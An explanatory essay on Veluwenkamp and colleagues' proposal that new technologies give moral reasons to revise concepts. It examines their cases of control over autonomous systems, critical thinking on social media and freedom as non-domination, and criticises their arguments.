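# Herman Veluwenkamp and co-authors on technology as a reason to revise moral concepts

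## Why new technology can make a moral concept inadequate

Conceptual engineering means designing, evaluating and improving concepts, as opposed to describing the ones people already have. Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022), in *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, argue that new technology often calls for this work in ethics. A technology can bring a moral concept, as people currently use it, into conflict with their moral judgements, and revising the concept is one way to resolve the conflict. Veluwenkamp and colleagues add that philosophers of technology already make such revisions but seldom recognise them as conceptual engineering, and so miss what others have worked out about the method.

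When the paper appeared, Herman Veluwenkamp, Jonne Maas and Lavinia Marin were at Delft University of Technology, and Marianna Capasso was at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. Veluwenkamp, now at the University of Groningen, developed the idea and led the writing. The paper discusses three cases: control, critical thinking and freedom. Marin wrote the section on critical thinking, and Maas and Capasso wrote the one on freedom.

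The idea came out of discussions at Delft, where philosophers had spent decades translating ethical values into requirements for engineers. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) recall in a footnote to *Design for values and conceptual engineering* that the group realised at the end of 2020 that the concepts it was translating might be inadequate. Its members began to reread debates in the philosophy of technology as problems of conceptual engineering. The first result was a popular article, *Tech Philosophers Explain The Bigger Issues With Digital Platforms*, published in 3 Quarks Daily in February 2021. It started from the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Thirteen people signed it, including all four who wrote the 2022 paper.

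### Describing concepts and redesigning them

The Delft philosophers take their definition of conceptual engineering from David Chalmers. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (2020), Chalmers models it on ordinary engineering and defines it as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. Designing a concept can mean giving a definition or a set of paradigm cases. Implementing it means using it, and perhaps getting others to use it. Evaluating it means judging how well it serves its purpose. A poor evaluation leads to repairs, and the cycle starts again. Chalmers wants the term to cover making new concepts as well as repairing old ones. One of his examples of a new concept is Miranda Fricker's "epistemic injustice", the wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. The technological cases are mostly repairs, in which people keep a familiar concept but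 change how they understand it.

Conceptual analysis succeeds when it gives a true account of what a word such as "knows" means, whereas conceptual engineering asks what the word should mean. Cappelen (2018), in *Conceptual Engineering*, illustrates the difference with the dispute over whether waterboarding is torture. If a god who knew all the facts about meaning announced that the English word "torture" does not cover waterboarding, the analyst would have a complete answer, but the dispute would almost certainly go on, because the parties care about what the word ought to cover.

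Cappelen also gives a general argument for taking the engineer's question seriously. Any word could have had many meanings close to its present one. The present meaning came about through a messy process that nobody controlled, so it would be surprising if it were the best of them. People's purposes also change, and he names technological change as one of the causes. A meaning that served earlier purposes well enough may serve the new ones badly.

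Veluwenkamp and colleagues adopt Cappelen's distinction between two kinds of defect in concepts. Some defects are semantic. Early emotivists, for example, held that normative words are meaningless, and some philosophers think the concept of truth is incoherent because of the liar paradox (the sentence "this sentence is false" is true if it is false, and false if it is true). Other defects are moral, political or social, and a concept can have these without being semantically defective. Marriage is the standard example. Where only opposite-sex couples can marry, the concept involves no contradiction and people can apply it without difficulty, but the exclusion may lead them to see same-sex relationships as inferior. If the point of the concept is to give close relationships a special legal and social status, a version that includes same-sex couples is better. Cappelen leaves open whether the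 introduction of same-sex marriage changed the meaning of "marriage". One could hold that only the law on who may marry changed.

Sally Haslanger's work on gender is the model for revising a concept with an openly political motive. *Gender and Race* (Haslanger 2000) distinguishes several ways of asking what gender is. One could try to spell out the ordinary concept, or to find out what kind of thing, if any, people's gender vocabulary in fact picks out. Haslanger instead asks what anyone needs the concept for, and which concept would serve that purpose best. She wants a tool against injustice, so she defines gender by social position. Women, on her definition, are roughly those whom a society places in a subordinate position on the basis of sexual difference. She does not offer this as a report of ordinary usage, which it would describe very badly. The definition implies that a just society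 would contain females but no women, and Haslanger accepts this as a feminist goal.

Like Haslanger's revisions, the ones that interest Veluwenkamp and colleagues address a moral problem with a concept. Haslanger responds to a long-standing injustice, whereas the philosophers of technology respond to a new situation.

### Concept and conception

People who revise a concept in this way can be accused of changing the subject. Haslanger raises this objection to her own project, which might answer questions that nobody was asking. Veluwenkamp and colleagues begin their reply with a distinction from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls observed that people who disagree about justice still agree on the need for principles that assign basic rights and duties and divide the benefits and burdens of social cooperation. This shared role for the principles specifies the *concept* of justice. Each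 set of principles proposed for the role is a *conception* of justice, such as Rawls's own, justice as fairness.

The meaning of a concept is partly indeterminate, and a conception makes it more precise without changing the topic. Defining justice as a blue sky would be precise, but it would change the topic, because a blue sky has nothing to do with assigning rights and duties. A libertarian who rejects Rawls's principles in favour of strict property rights is still talking about justice. Two conceptions share a topic if they are similar enough, often because they play the same role. Veluwenkamp and colleagues leave open whether other factors can also make conceptions similar enough.

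The distinction allows a reformer to offer a new account of control or freedom as a better answer to the old question. Keeping the old word can also matter for practical reasons. Cappelen imagines a law that gives same-sex couples all the rights and duties of marriage under an invented name. Such a law would not have satisfied everyone who campaigned for same-sex marriage, because the word "marriage" itself affects people, apart from the rights that go with it.

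### From a new context to a reason for revision

Veluwenkamp and colleagues define morally motivated conceptual engineering as the search for the best conceptions when moral judgements conflict with new contexts. This definition skips a step, because a context is a state of affairs and cannot itself contradict a judgement. A judgement can conflict only with a verdict about the context, and reaching that verdict requires applying some conception. Elsewhere they describe the conflict more fully, as one between a technology, people's moral judgements and the relevant moral concepts.

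Trust is a simple example, although they raise it only as a question and the details here go beyond theirs. Blockchain and quantum encryption can guarantee mathematically that the parties to a contract will comply with it. This is a new context, since people used to rely on promises the other side could break. Suppose that people discussing the technology think of trust as well-founded confidence that the other party will perform. That is then the *operative conception*, the one that people in the debate are using and that leads to the conflict, whether or not it is dominant in society. On this conception, the parties to a blockchain contract trust each other completely. Many people would disagree. They would say that trusting someone partly means crediting them with good will, and that a party who could not have cheated has done nothing to earn that credit. This conflict gives a reason to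 look for a *target conception*, one that is better for this context, and a conception of trust as a moral relation is an obvious candidate. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven mention the same choice, between trust as reliability and trust in a moral sense, and point out that designers would have to give users different evidence in each case.

Before the technology arrived, the operative conception caused little trouble. When a promise depended largely on the good will of the person who made it, confidence in the outcome and belief in the person's good will mostly went together, so nobody had to choose between them. A conception can therefore become morally defective without any change in its content. Veluwenkamp and colleagues argue more generally that a conception's moral adequacy depends on the context, and that new technologies matter to ethics because they keep producing contexts in which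 the old conceptions are untested.

They call the resulting reason for revision important but *defeasible*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. They do not list those considerations, but revision has at least two alternatives. One can give up the moral judgement, or keep both the judgement and the conception and restrict the technology so that the context that causes the problem never arises. For example, the view that responsibility requires the physical ability to intervene has led to calls for a ban on fully autonomous cars.

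A conflict of this kind differs from moral uncertainty, which on one philosophical account means not knowing which of several rival theories to believe when they recommend different actions. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022), studied the introduction of the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and the concept of brain death. They found that people were unsure how to interpret their situation and which concepts and attitudes fitted it, rather than which moral theory to believe. Veluwenkamp and colleagues agree that the problem does not come from the choice of theory. Someone who resolved the dispute between utilitarians and Kantians would still not know whether the parties to a blockchain contract trust one another.

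Veluwenkamp and colleagues also distinguish their cases from disputes about when a descriptive term with moral weight, such as "pregnant" or "dead", applies. Until the home test arrived in the late 1970s, a woman who wanted medical confirmation of a pregnancy went to a doctor. With the test she could find out earlier, alone, and decide what to do before any doctor knew. One practitioner had already written to the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1976 to ask for legislation limiting such kits. Doctors and prospective parents had to reconsider who had the authority to establish a pregnancy and when a couple began to have the responsibilities of parents. In disputes like this, people are unsure how to apply a term to a new case, whereas in the conflicts that interest Veluwenkamp and colleagues, people know how to apply the operative conception but object to the result.

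The two sorts of case are not sharply separate and differ mainly in where the difficulty begins. Nickel and colleagues found that doctors who did not know whether a patient on a ventilator was dead were therefore unsure how they ought to treat the patient. Control, if it means the physical ability to intervene, is also a fairly descriptive concept that matters morally because of its link to responsibility.

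### Why the conception should give way

When a conception's verdict conflicts with a moral judgement, the conflict alone does not show which is mistaken. Veluwenkamp and colleagues reject the conception because of the purpose moral concepts serve. In debates about autonomous machines, people need the concept of control to attribute responsibility properly. A conception of control that leads them to blame the wrong person fails at that task. Its moral defect is therefore a failure of function, which is a reason to revise it.

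This works only if the judgement is right. Someone who accepts the operative conception can reply that the person it picks out really is to blame, and that those who feel otherwise should reconsider. Veluwenkamp and colleagues support the judgement mostly with moral intuitions they expect their readers to share. They acknowledge that whether one conception serves its function better than another is a matter for normative debate.

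History gives some reason to be careful with such intuitions, because technology changes moral judgements as well as contexts. Regulators in the United States approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. Nickel and colleagues describe students and staff at a Californian university who were still unsure in the late 1960s whether the campus health service should provide birth control to students. Reproductive autonomy and privacy later replaced chastity and fidelity in public discussion of sexual morality. Attitudes to the home pregnancy test changed similarly. Health officials and advice books at first associated women who used it with promiscuity, but people later praised these women for taking charge of their own bodies. A philosopher who revised the concept of sexual responsibility in 1965 to fit the judgements of the time would have relied on judgements that were already losing support.

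Haslanger is less exposed to this difficulty. She begins from a general claim, that societies on the whole privilege people with male bodies, and from a commitment to justice that she can defend without appealing to reactions to particular cases. A defender of the 2022 proposal could similarly require that a judgement have support beyond the first response to a new device before anyone redesigns a concept around it. Rawls recommended adjusting principles and considered judgements to each other until they fit, with either open to revision. The word "defeasible" leaves room for that procedure. However, Veluwenkamp and colleagues give no test for when the judgement should yield, so their case for revising the conception depends on the judgement surviving scrutiny and on people needing the concept for the sake of the value that the judgement expresses.

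## Three cases: control, critical thinking and freedom

In each of the three cases in their 2022 paper, Veluwenkamp and colleagues start with an operative conception, identify a conflict between it and moral judgements, and arrive at a target conception. The moral judgements and the evidence for them differ considerably between cases.

### Control

Philosophers usually hold that people are responsible for an action only if they are adequately aware of its consequences (the epistemic condition) and have enough control over it (the control condition). Most of their disputes about control have concerned determinism. The operative conception in the first case is a simpler one used by engineers, on which anyone physically able to intervene in a system's operation has operational control over it.

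The engineering conception has two implications for cars that Veluwenkamp and colleagues reject. First, a driver who has switched on adaptive cruise control can still brake and steer, so they are a candidate for blame whenever something goes wrong. Second, nobody can intervene in a fully autonomous car, so nobody meets the control condition, and some people conclude that the law should forbid such cars. Driverless cars are now in everyday commercial use. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day.

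The argument for a ban appeals to a *responsibility gap*, a situation in which an autonomous system does harm and it would be wrong to hold anyone responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes the problem for machines that keep learning while in use. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting and suffers a considerable loss. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since installation, so nobody could have predicted what it did. A machine that learns by trial and error will also make some errors however well its makers do their work. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, and that traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close the gap. Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about military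 robots. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies*, a book chapter on the debate, attributes to both philosophers a view on which nobody is responsible if a self-driving car hits someone.

Veluwenkamp and colleagues say in a footnote that Matthias and Sparrow endorse the engineering conception of control. This is inaccurate for Matthias, who requires a responsible person to know the relevant facts, decide freely and have suitable alternatives. In his example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks the technician is not responsible for the loss, even though he was operating the vehicle. Matthias's responsibility gap arises because nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do, and a richer conception of control does not remove that difficulty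 by itself.

The paper's other example of a gap comes from *The Social Dilemma*. The film portrays the developers of social media algorithms as ordinary people who are part of something larger and do not control what they have built. If responsibility requires control, they are not to blame for the harm, and it is implausible to blame the users or the algorithms instead. Veluwenkamp and colleagues answer that these systems often serve the companies' interests quite well, and that anyone who can see a gap coming has a responsibility to prevent it. But the example fits the engineering conception poorly, because a developer who can rewrite a recommendation algorithm is physically able to intervene and so has operational control. Excusing the developers requires a more demanding conception, such as Matthias's.

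The target conception is *meaningful human control*, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp and colleagues take their account of it from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven 2018), which adapts a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to Fischer and Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include machines and turn these requirements into a tracking condition and a tracing condition.

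The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it with Robert Nozick's analysis of knowledge, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. They give the example of an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A car that braked for pedestrians only because of the road markings where they usually cross would fail in the same way. For cars, the relevant reasons include the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but probably not a driver's private interpretation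 of them.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Suppose a car's engineers know its limits but assume the driver will answer for any accident, while the driver accepts this responsibility but overestimates the car. Nobody then meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version of this situation.

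Neither condition mentions the physical ability to intervene. A driver who could brake, but does not know enough to brake at the right moment, therefore lacks meaningful human control, while a car that nobody can steer may be under it. Veluwenkamp and colleagues want both verdicts. But we can reach the same verdict about the driver without a new conception of control. Responsibility also has an epistemic condition, and a driver who could not have known that it was time to brake fails it, however much operational control the driver had. Meaningful human control moves this knowledge into the control condition. The fully autonomous car is the stronger reason for revision, because there we cannot find a responsible person by appealing to the epistemic condition.

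Veluwenkamp and colleagues make a logical slip here. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, they introduce tracking and tracing as *necessary* conditions for meaningful human control. But they then treat the conditions as *sufficient*, writing that a system that meets both is under meaningful human control and inferring that responsibility gaps can be avoided. A system that fails a necessary condition is out of control, but meeting both conditions does not show that a gap has closed.

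The difference matters because of how much tracking a system needs. Veluwenkamp and colleagues write that a system that meets the tracking condition will always act in line with an agent's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask only for responsiveness on a sufficient number of occasions, and they accept systems whose behaviour is probabilistic. A car could therefore satisfy the condition and still, on a rare occasion, fail to respond to a child in the road. People will then ask who is responsible. The tracing condition provides a candidate, perhaps an engineer who knew the failure rate and accepted responsibility for it. Matthias would object that such statistics don't guarantee against errors, and so don't help to settle who is responsible. Anyone who holds the engineer responsible must think that knowingly releasing a machine with a certain risk of error is enough, even if nobody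 could have predicted the particular error. This view is plausible, and people apply it to other dangerous products, but it needs an argument beyond the two conditions.

### Critical thinking

Critical thinking became a popular educational goal after the Second World War, when philosophers and educational researchers asked how to prevent new populist dictatorships. They hoped that citizens with the right skills would see through propaganda. On the operative conception, critical thinking is deliberate and takes effort, and it depends on personal virtues such as curiosity, open-mindedness and intellectual courage. The virtues matter because conspiracy theorists also think for themselves. These skills and virtues belong to the individual, who can supposedly use them in any environment, however hostile.

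Some scholars have responded to misinformation and polarisation on social media by proposing more education in critical thinking, or nudges that prompt users to practise it. Veluwenkamp and colleagues object to the view of responsibility behind these proposals. Users who share misinformation do harm others, by polluting an environment that everyone uses. But if critical thinking is a purely individual achievement, the fault lies with users who failed to exercise it. Veluwenkamp and colleagues consider this victim blaming, because the problem is structural and the platforms' role is ignored.

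They also argue that the operative conception demands too much. Posts on social media reach people in different situations, so the same statement can inform one user and be noise to another. Users cannot reasonably tell which posts deserve scrutiny, so to be safe they would have to examine everything. Nobody can do this, and trying would turn a way of thinking meant for difficult questions into a constant routine.

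The target conception of critical thinking treats the thinker and the cognitive environment as a unit. Veluwenkamp and colleagues argue that dispositions to think critically depend on the environment, since friendly environments trigger them and hostile ones stifle them. Designers could make an environment friendlier by slowing users down, diversifying their sources and personalising less.

A defender of the operative conception can accept nearly all of this. A platform's design may make critical thinking harder without being part of what critical thinking is, just as noise makes it harder to concentrate although a quiet room is not part of concentration. The charge of victim blaming does not show otherwise, because one can excuse people for failing at something that circumstances made very difficult, and blame whoever created those circumstances. The target conception may still be useful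 in practice, since it directs educators' attention to platforms as well as to pupils. But the premises about triggering and stifling support only the claim that platforms causally affect critical thinking, not the target conception's further claim that their design is part of it.

To show that design can help, Veluwenkamp and colleagues cite experiments in which, they report, users learned to ask themselves whether a piece of news was misinformation and, after a few rounds, took the habit with them to other platforms. Their source is Lutzke, Drummond and colleagues (2019), in *Priming critical thinking*, who did something more modest. In September 2018 they showed 2,750 adults in the United States one Facebook post each about climate change, either fake or real. A control group saw only the post. Another group first read four questions to consider, for example whether they recognised the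 news organisation and whether the post seemed politically motivated. A third group read the same questions and rated how important each one was. Participants then rated how far they trusted the post and how likely they were to "like" or share it. The average ratings for the fake posts were:

| Group | Trust (1–10) | Like (1–11) | Share (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.28 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Read the questions | 3.93 | 4.12 | 4.00 |
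| Read and rated the questions | 4.03 | 4.00 | 3.80 |

The questions did not make people more suspicious of real news, for which the average sharing score was 5.65 both in the control group and among those who rated the questions. However, the effects on fake news were small. The significant ones had a partial eta squared between 0.006 and 0.019, so the questions accounted for at most about 2 percent of the variation that the other measured factors left unexplained. The effects were also uneven. For instance, among participants who doubted that humans cause climate change, reading the questions reduced trust but did not significantly reduce willingness to share.

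The experiment could not show whether participants formed a habit that carries over to other platforms. Each participant saw one post in one survey, immediately after the questions, and reported their intentions. There was no follow-up and no second platform. Lutzke and colleagues warn against assuming that one prompt would still work after repeated exposure to fake news, and they call for longer studies. They also excluded 998 people who failed an attention check, nearly a quarter of those who responded, although inattentive readers are an important part of the problem on a real news feed.

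The experiment is also hard to use as evidence for the target conception, because it put questions to individual readers and did not change the platform. A later study in *Nature* suggests why such prompts might work. According to DeSmog's *Nudging Social Media Users to Think Critically Helps Slow the Spread* (2021), most of the Twitter and Facebook users surveyed did not want to spread fake news and rated accuracy as important. If so, many users already have the right values but fail to act on them while scrolling. That supports the judgement that blaming their character is a mistake, and it is compatible with either conception.

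The paper gives even weaker support for its claim about filter bubbles. Veluwenkamp and colleagues say that personalisation traps users among opinions they already share, but they cite only Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. How far algorithms isolate people is an empirical question, which a book of that age cannot settle for the platforms of 2022 or later. The claim also fits badly with their complaint that users engage in polarising debates and demonise the opposing side, since people who argue with opponents online do encounter them. Most of the case does not depend on filter bubbles, because the quantity of information and the difficulty of telling which posts matter are separate problems, but the recommendation to personalise less is more vulnerable to these objections.

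### Freedom

The operative conception of freedom comes from the liberal tradition. Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, which concerns self-realisation and self-determination. Liberals and libertarians typically use the negative conception, on which people lose freedom when others intentionally intervene and leave them with fewer or worse options. Berlin compared options to doors and asked how many are open to a person and which ones.

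Veluwenkamp and colleagues test this conception on the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which data on millions of Facebook users were collected without their knowledge and used for political profiling. The profiling did not seem to remove any of the users' options. Yet many people felt that it had manipulated them, and Veluwenkamp and colleagues judge that it restricted their freedom in a way that the negative conception does not capture.

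They take a further example from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and two co-authors, who compare the power of the large platforms to a loaded gun on a table. Nobody is picking it up at the moment, but leaving it there may not be safe. When Fukuyama and his co-authors made the comparison in November 2020, Twitter was already fact-checking Donald Trump. They worried that such measures, just or not, depend on who is in charge of the company. Twitter banned Trump in January 2021, and a new owner reversed the ban in late 2022.

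Veluwenkamp and colleagues' target conception is *freedom as non-domination*, which Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner revived from the republican tradition. On this view, a person is free if nobody has the power to interfere in their life arbitrarily, that is, without having to answer for it. The standard example is a slave whose master happens never to interfere. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. In Pettit's version of Berlin's image, freedom requires both open doors and the absence of a doorkeeper who can close or hide one with impunity. Platform users are likewise unfree on this view as long as companies can interfere with them unaccountably, even if the companies never do.

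The loaded gun supports this conception better than Cambridge Analytica does. If Cambridge Analytica manipulated voters, it interfered with them without removing options, and a liberal could account for this by counting manipulation as interference. Only the loaded gun concerns power that nobody is using, so the argument for non-domination depends mainly on that example.

Non-domination does help with a tension elsewhere in the paper. Veluwenkamp and colleagues recommend that designers nudge users towards reflection in the case of critical thinking, but in the case of freedom they worry about "hypernudges", which use personal data to steer each individual more effectively. A republican can distinguish the two by asking whether users know about a nudge and can contest it. The victims of Cambridge Analytica could not contest the profiling because they did not know about it.

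Defenders of non-interference have a stronger case than the paper suggests. It names Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as "pure negative theorists", for whom people are unfree to do something if the conduct or dispositions of others make it impossible. Because dispositions count, if a platform would delete a certain kind of post whenever anyone tried to publish it, no user is free to publish it, even if nobody ever tries. An unexercised power can therefore reduce negative freedom.

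A defender can add that the more likely a company is to interfere, the less free its users are. Companies that answer to nobody are probably more likely to interfere than companies supervised by courts and regulators, so checks and balances protect freedom as non-interference too. Fukuyama's image of a loaded gun on a table fits this explanation well. The gun is dangerous because somebody may fire it, and the natural response is to ask how likely that is.

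The two views disagree about a company that has unchecked power but will almost certainly never use it. A republican would say that its users are still unfree, like the slave of a kindly master. A defender of non-interference would say that the users have nearly all the freedom they could want, and that any remaining objection concerns something else, such as their inferior standing. Veluwenkamp and colleagues stress the unequal relation between companies and society, but one can condemn an inequality without calling it a loss of freedom.

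Republicans can reply that it matters why interference is unlikely. Users who are protected only by the company's goodwill have a reason to stay in its favour, whereas users protected by law can ignore what it wants. A defender of freedom as non-interference can also count some of this as interference, since a user who can either criticise the company or keep an account, but not both, has lost a combination of options. The two sides still disagree about a user who has nothing to fear and does not change their behaviour, but whose security depends entirely on the company's goodwill. Moral judgements support preferring non-domination only if we judge that this user is unfree, and the examples of Cambridge Analytica and the loaded gun do not establish that.

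## How a better conception is chosen and built into a design

In all three cases, philosophers had more than one conception to choose from. Veluwenkamp and colleagues use the cases to work out how to choose. They ask what makes a conception the best one, whether adopting it changes the topic, how widely the revision applies, and whether anyone has to invent a new conception.

### Choosing by function

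In *A Pragmatic Method for Conceptual Ethics*, Thomasson contrasts two approaches to choosing concepts. On the *metaphysical* approach, we should choose concepts that match the structure of the world. "Electron" is then a better concept than "electron or cow", because electrons belong together in a way that electrons and cows do not. Thomasson objects that neither empirical research nor conceptual analysis can discover the metaphysical facts this approach relies on. On the *pragmatic* approach, which she defends, we ask what a concept is for and choose the one that serves this purpose best. Once we have a purpose, empirical facts limit which concepts can serve it, so the choice is not arbitrary.

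Veluwenkamp and colleagues grant that the metaphysical approach suits scientific concepts, but think their own cases support the pragmatic one. A driver using adaptive cruise control has causal control over the car but may lack meaningful human control. Both descriptions are true, so we cannot choose between the two conceptions by asking which description is true. Veluwenkamp and colleagues choose meaningful human control because it better serves the concept's role in attributing responsibility. In their view, the function of critical thinking is to ensure that informed citizens support democratic values, and the function of freedom is to indicate a desirable relation to the powerful.

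A less pragmatic philosopher could accept the example about the driver and still hold that there is a fact about which kind of control responsibility requires, and that the correct conception is the one that captures it. This philosopher and a more pragmatic one would recommend the same conception to a designer, so their disagreement has little effect on practice.

### Whether a revision changes the topic

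Peter Strawson objected to Rudolf Carnap's plan to replace some everyday concepts with exact scientific ones. He argued that using the new concepts would change the subject rather than solve philosophical problems about the old ones. Critics of meaningful human control similarly complain that its proponents are no longer talking about control.

Veluwenkamp and colleagues reply first that the debate about autonomous systems should focus on conceptions of control suitably related to attributions of responsibility. They then argue that, among these, meaningful human control serves the function best. A critic therefore cannot refute this argument by citing the ordinary use of "control", and has to show that the debate should be about something other than responsibility.

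However, two conceptions can serve the same function without seeming to share a topic. Suppose the fairest arrangement for driverless cars were to hold the registered owner responsible for every accident. Defining "control" as registered ownership would then serve the function of attributing responsibility very well, but owning a car is not a way of controlling it. Veluwenkamp and colleagues allow for such cases in a footnote, where they claim only that playing the same role is *sometimes* a reason to regard two conceptions as sharing a topic.

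In *Deflating the functional turn in conceptual engineering*, which the footnote cites, Riggs (2021) argues against using any substantive notion of function to explain when two concepts are about the same thing. One such notion is *etiological* function, the effect that explains why something exists or persists. A community might have a concept of marriage that is psychologically identical to ours but persists because of quite different effects. The two concepts would have different etiological functions, although they seem to be the same. Riggs makes a similar point about *system* functions, which are contributions to the capacities of a larger system.

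A year later, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven drop the earlier qualification and assume, roughly, that two conceptions share a topic if and only if they serve the same function. This is a problem for their account of Haslanger, because they describe her as keeping the concepts of race and gender while giving them a new function, which by their criterion would change the topic.

### Local revisions and borrowed conceptions

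Veluwenkamp and colleagues reject two extreme views about how conceptions compare. *Conception relativists* hold that no coherent conception is better than another, but Veluwenkamp and colleagues think the engineering conception of control is coherent and still morally defective for autonomous systems. *Conception imperialists* hold that the best conception in one context is the best in every context. Meaningful human control is a counterexample because its two conditions refer to a system's design history and its users, so they don't help us decide whether someone controls the movements of their own arm.

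Freedom may be a concept for which one conception is best everywhere. Philosophers have also applied the republican conception to medical care and immigration. Even if it were right in every context, that would not establish imperialism, which is a claim about all concepts. Veluwenkamp and colleagues add that one could reject non-domination as an account of political freedom and still accept it for digital technologies. This combination is consistent but hard to justify, because a state can imprison people and emigrating is much harder than closing an account. Someone who thinks that a state's unchecked power does not by itself make citizens unfree needs a special reason to think that a platform's unchecked power makes its users unfree.

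The republican conception also shows that a better conception need not be new. Its proponents developed it mainly for the relation between citizens and the state, and it needed little change to apply to companies and their users. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had to modify Fischer and Ravizza's theory more heavily before it could apply to machines. An advantage of borrowing a conception is that it comes with a worked-out theory. For example, republicans already hold that citizens must be able to contest the decisions of those in power, which gives regulators a definite requirement to impose on platforms.

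### Who fixes the function

On the pragmatic approach, deciding what a concept is for largely settles which conception to choose. If we used "control" to tell bystanders who can stop a machine in an emergency, the engineering conception would easily be the best. Veluwenkamp and colleagues have a good defence for tying control to responsibility instead, because their opponents also connect the two but disagree about which conception serves that function. Sparrow, for example, objects to autonomous weapons because he thinks nobody could be responsible for what they do.

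They have no such agreement in the case of freedom. Saying that freedom indicates a desirable relation to the powerful already treats it as a relation between people of unequal power, whereas negative freedom concerns a person's options. A liberal would more naturally say that the concept indicates what people can do without others stopping them, and non-interference serves that function better. In 2023, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven also describe freedom's function as indicating a desirable relation to the powerful, but they call this description simplistic and say that they are assuming it. They add that it is plausibly what stakeholders mean when they ask a designer for freedom, but the stakeholders in their example are imaginary.

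A liberal could accept this function and still resist the conclusion. The word "desirable" leaves the main dispute open, since the desirable relation to a powerful company might be one in which the company leaves people alone. To rule this out, Veluwenkamp and colleagues have to rely on the same judgement about unused power that prompted the revision, so the appeal to function gives non-domination no independent support.

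Thomasson uses "conceptual engineering" for redesigning concepts while holding their function fixed, and "conceptual ethics" for asking which functions concepts should serve. In the two papers, the argument about control is mostly conceptual engineering in this sense, while the argument about freedom depends on an undefended claim in conceptual ethics.

### Conceptions as design requirements

The 2023 paper connects the choice of conceptions with Design for Values, a method for building moral values into technology. The method grew out of Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and others developed in computer science from the early 1990s. Designers who use it draw up a *value hierarchy* with three layers. The top layer contains values such as responsibility, the middle layer contains norms, which state what a value requires in a particular context, and the bottom layer contains design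 requirements that engineers can implement. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven point out that the method has no general procedure for choosing which conception of a value or norm to use.

Their main example is autonomous weapons. The value is responsibility: when a weapon does harm, it should be possible to hold someone responsible. The norm is that someone must be in control of the outcome. What engineers then have to build depends on the conception of control, which Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven represent as a set of inferences. In their notation, "X → Y" means that anyone who asserts X ought to accept Y. The conception they attribute to Sparrow is *operational control*:

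- A is responsible for O → A is in control of O
- A is in control of O → A can, or could, causally influence O

Johannes Himmelreich proposed *robust tracking control* as a rival:

- A is responsible for O → A is in control of O
- A is in control of O → O tracks A's decisions

An outcome tracks a person's decisions if there is an order they can give such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if they gave it, and would not occur if they did not.

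Suppose a drone bombs innocent people, and someone says that Yantha, the commanding officer, is responsible. On either conception, the speaker must accept that Yantha was in control of the bombing. If control means operational control, the speaker must also accept that Yantha could causally influence the bombing, so the weapon must be designed to let a human intervene in what it does. Sparrow thinks the weapon's autonomy rules this out, so engineers could meet the requirement only by making the weapon less autonomous. If control means robust tracking control, the speaker must accept that the bombing depended reliably on an order from Yantha. The weapon must then be designed to do what its commander orders in all relevantly similar situations, and not do it without that order. An autonomous weapon could meet this requirement even if nobody could call it back after launch.

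Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven word the rule for operational control too weakly to support Sparrow's conclusion, because an officer who launches an autonomous weapon causally influences everything it then does. Elsewhere they say that Sparrow means *direct* control, and the rule should include that word.

Robust tracking control has a different weakness. Suppose that Yantha orders an attack on a depot, but unusual light confuses the drone's sensors and it hits a school. The order to attack the depot would not have this result in all similar situations. An order to attack the school might, but Yantha gave no such order. The outcome does not track Yantha's decisions, so Yantha was not in control of it and is not responsible. As with the tracking condition for cars, meeting the requirement makes such accidents less likely but does not ensure that anyone is responsible when one happens. Veluwenkamp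 and van den Hoven conclude only that weapons that meet the requirement are compatible with justified attributions of responsibility.

### The design cycle

When designers suspect that a concept in their hierarchy is the wrong one, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven recommend three phases of conceptual work, which designers can repeat as needed.

The aim of the *discovery phase* is to find out what function the concept now has. One method is to begin with a typical case. Miranda Fricker starts her account of blame with a person who tells a wrongdoer, with feeling, that they are at fault. She concludes that the purpose of blame is to make the wrongdoer see things partly from the wronged person's point of view, and then explains self-blame and blame by third parties as derived from this case. The alternative is to trace the concept's history, as Nietzsche did with morality. This takes more work,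 but it can help when no single case is typical or when the needs that explain the concept lie in the past.

In the *justificatory phase*, designers ask whether the concept ought to have this function. If the concept belongs to a norm, they check that it translates the value above that norm. Control, for example, should make a person an appropriate candidate for responsibility. If the concept is itself the value at the top, they need to ask whether its function is worth designing for. They may conclude that we should abandon the concept, as Elizabeth Anscombe concluded about the moral "ought", which she thought made sense only against a background of belief in divine law.

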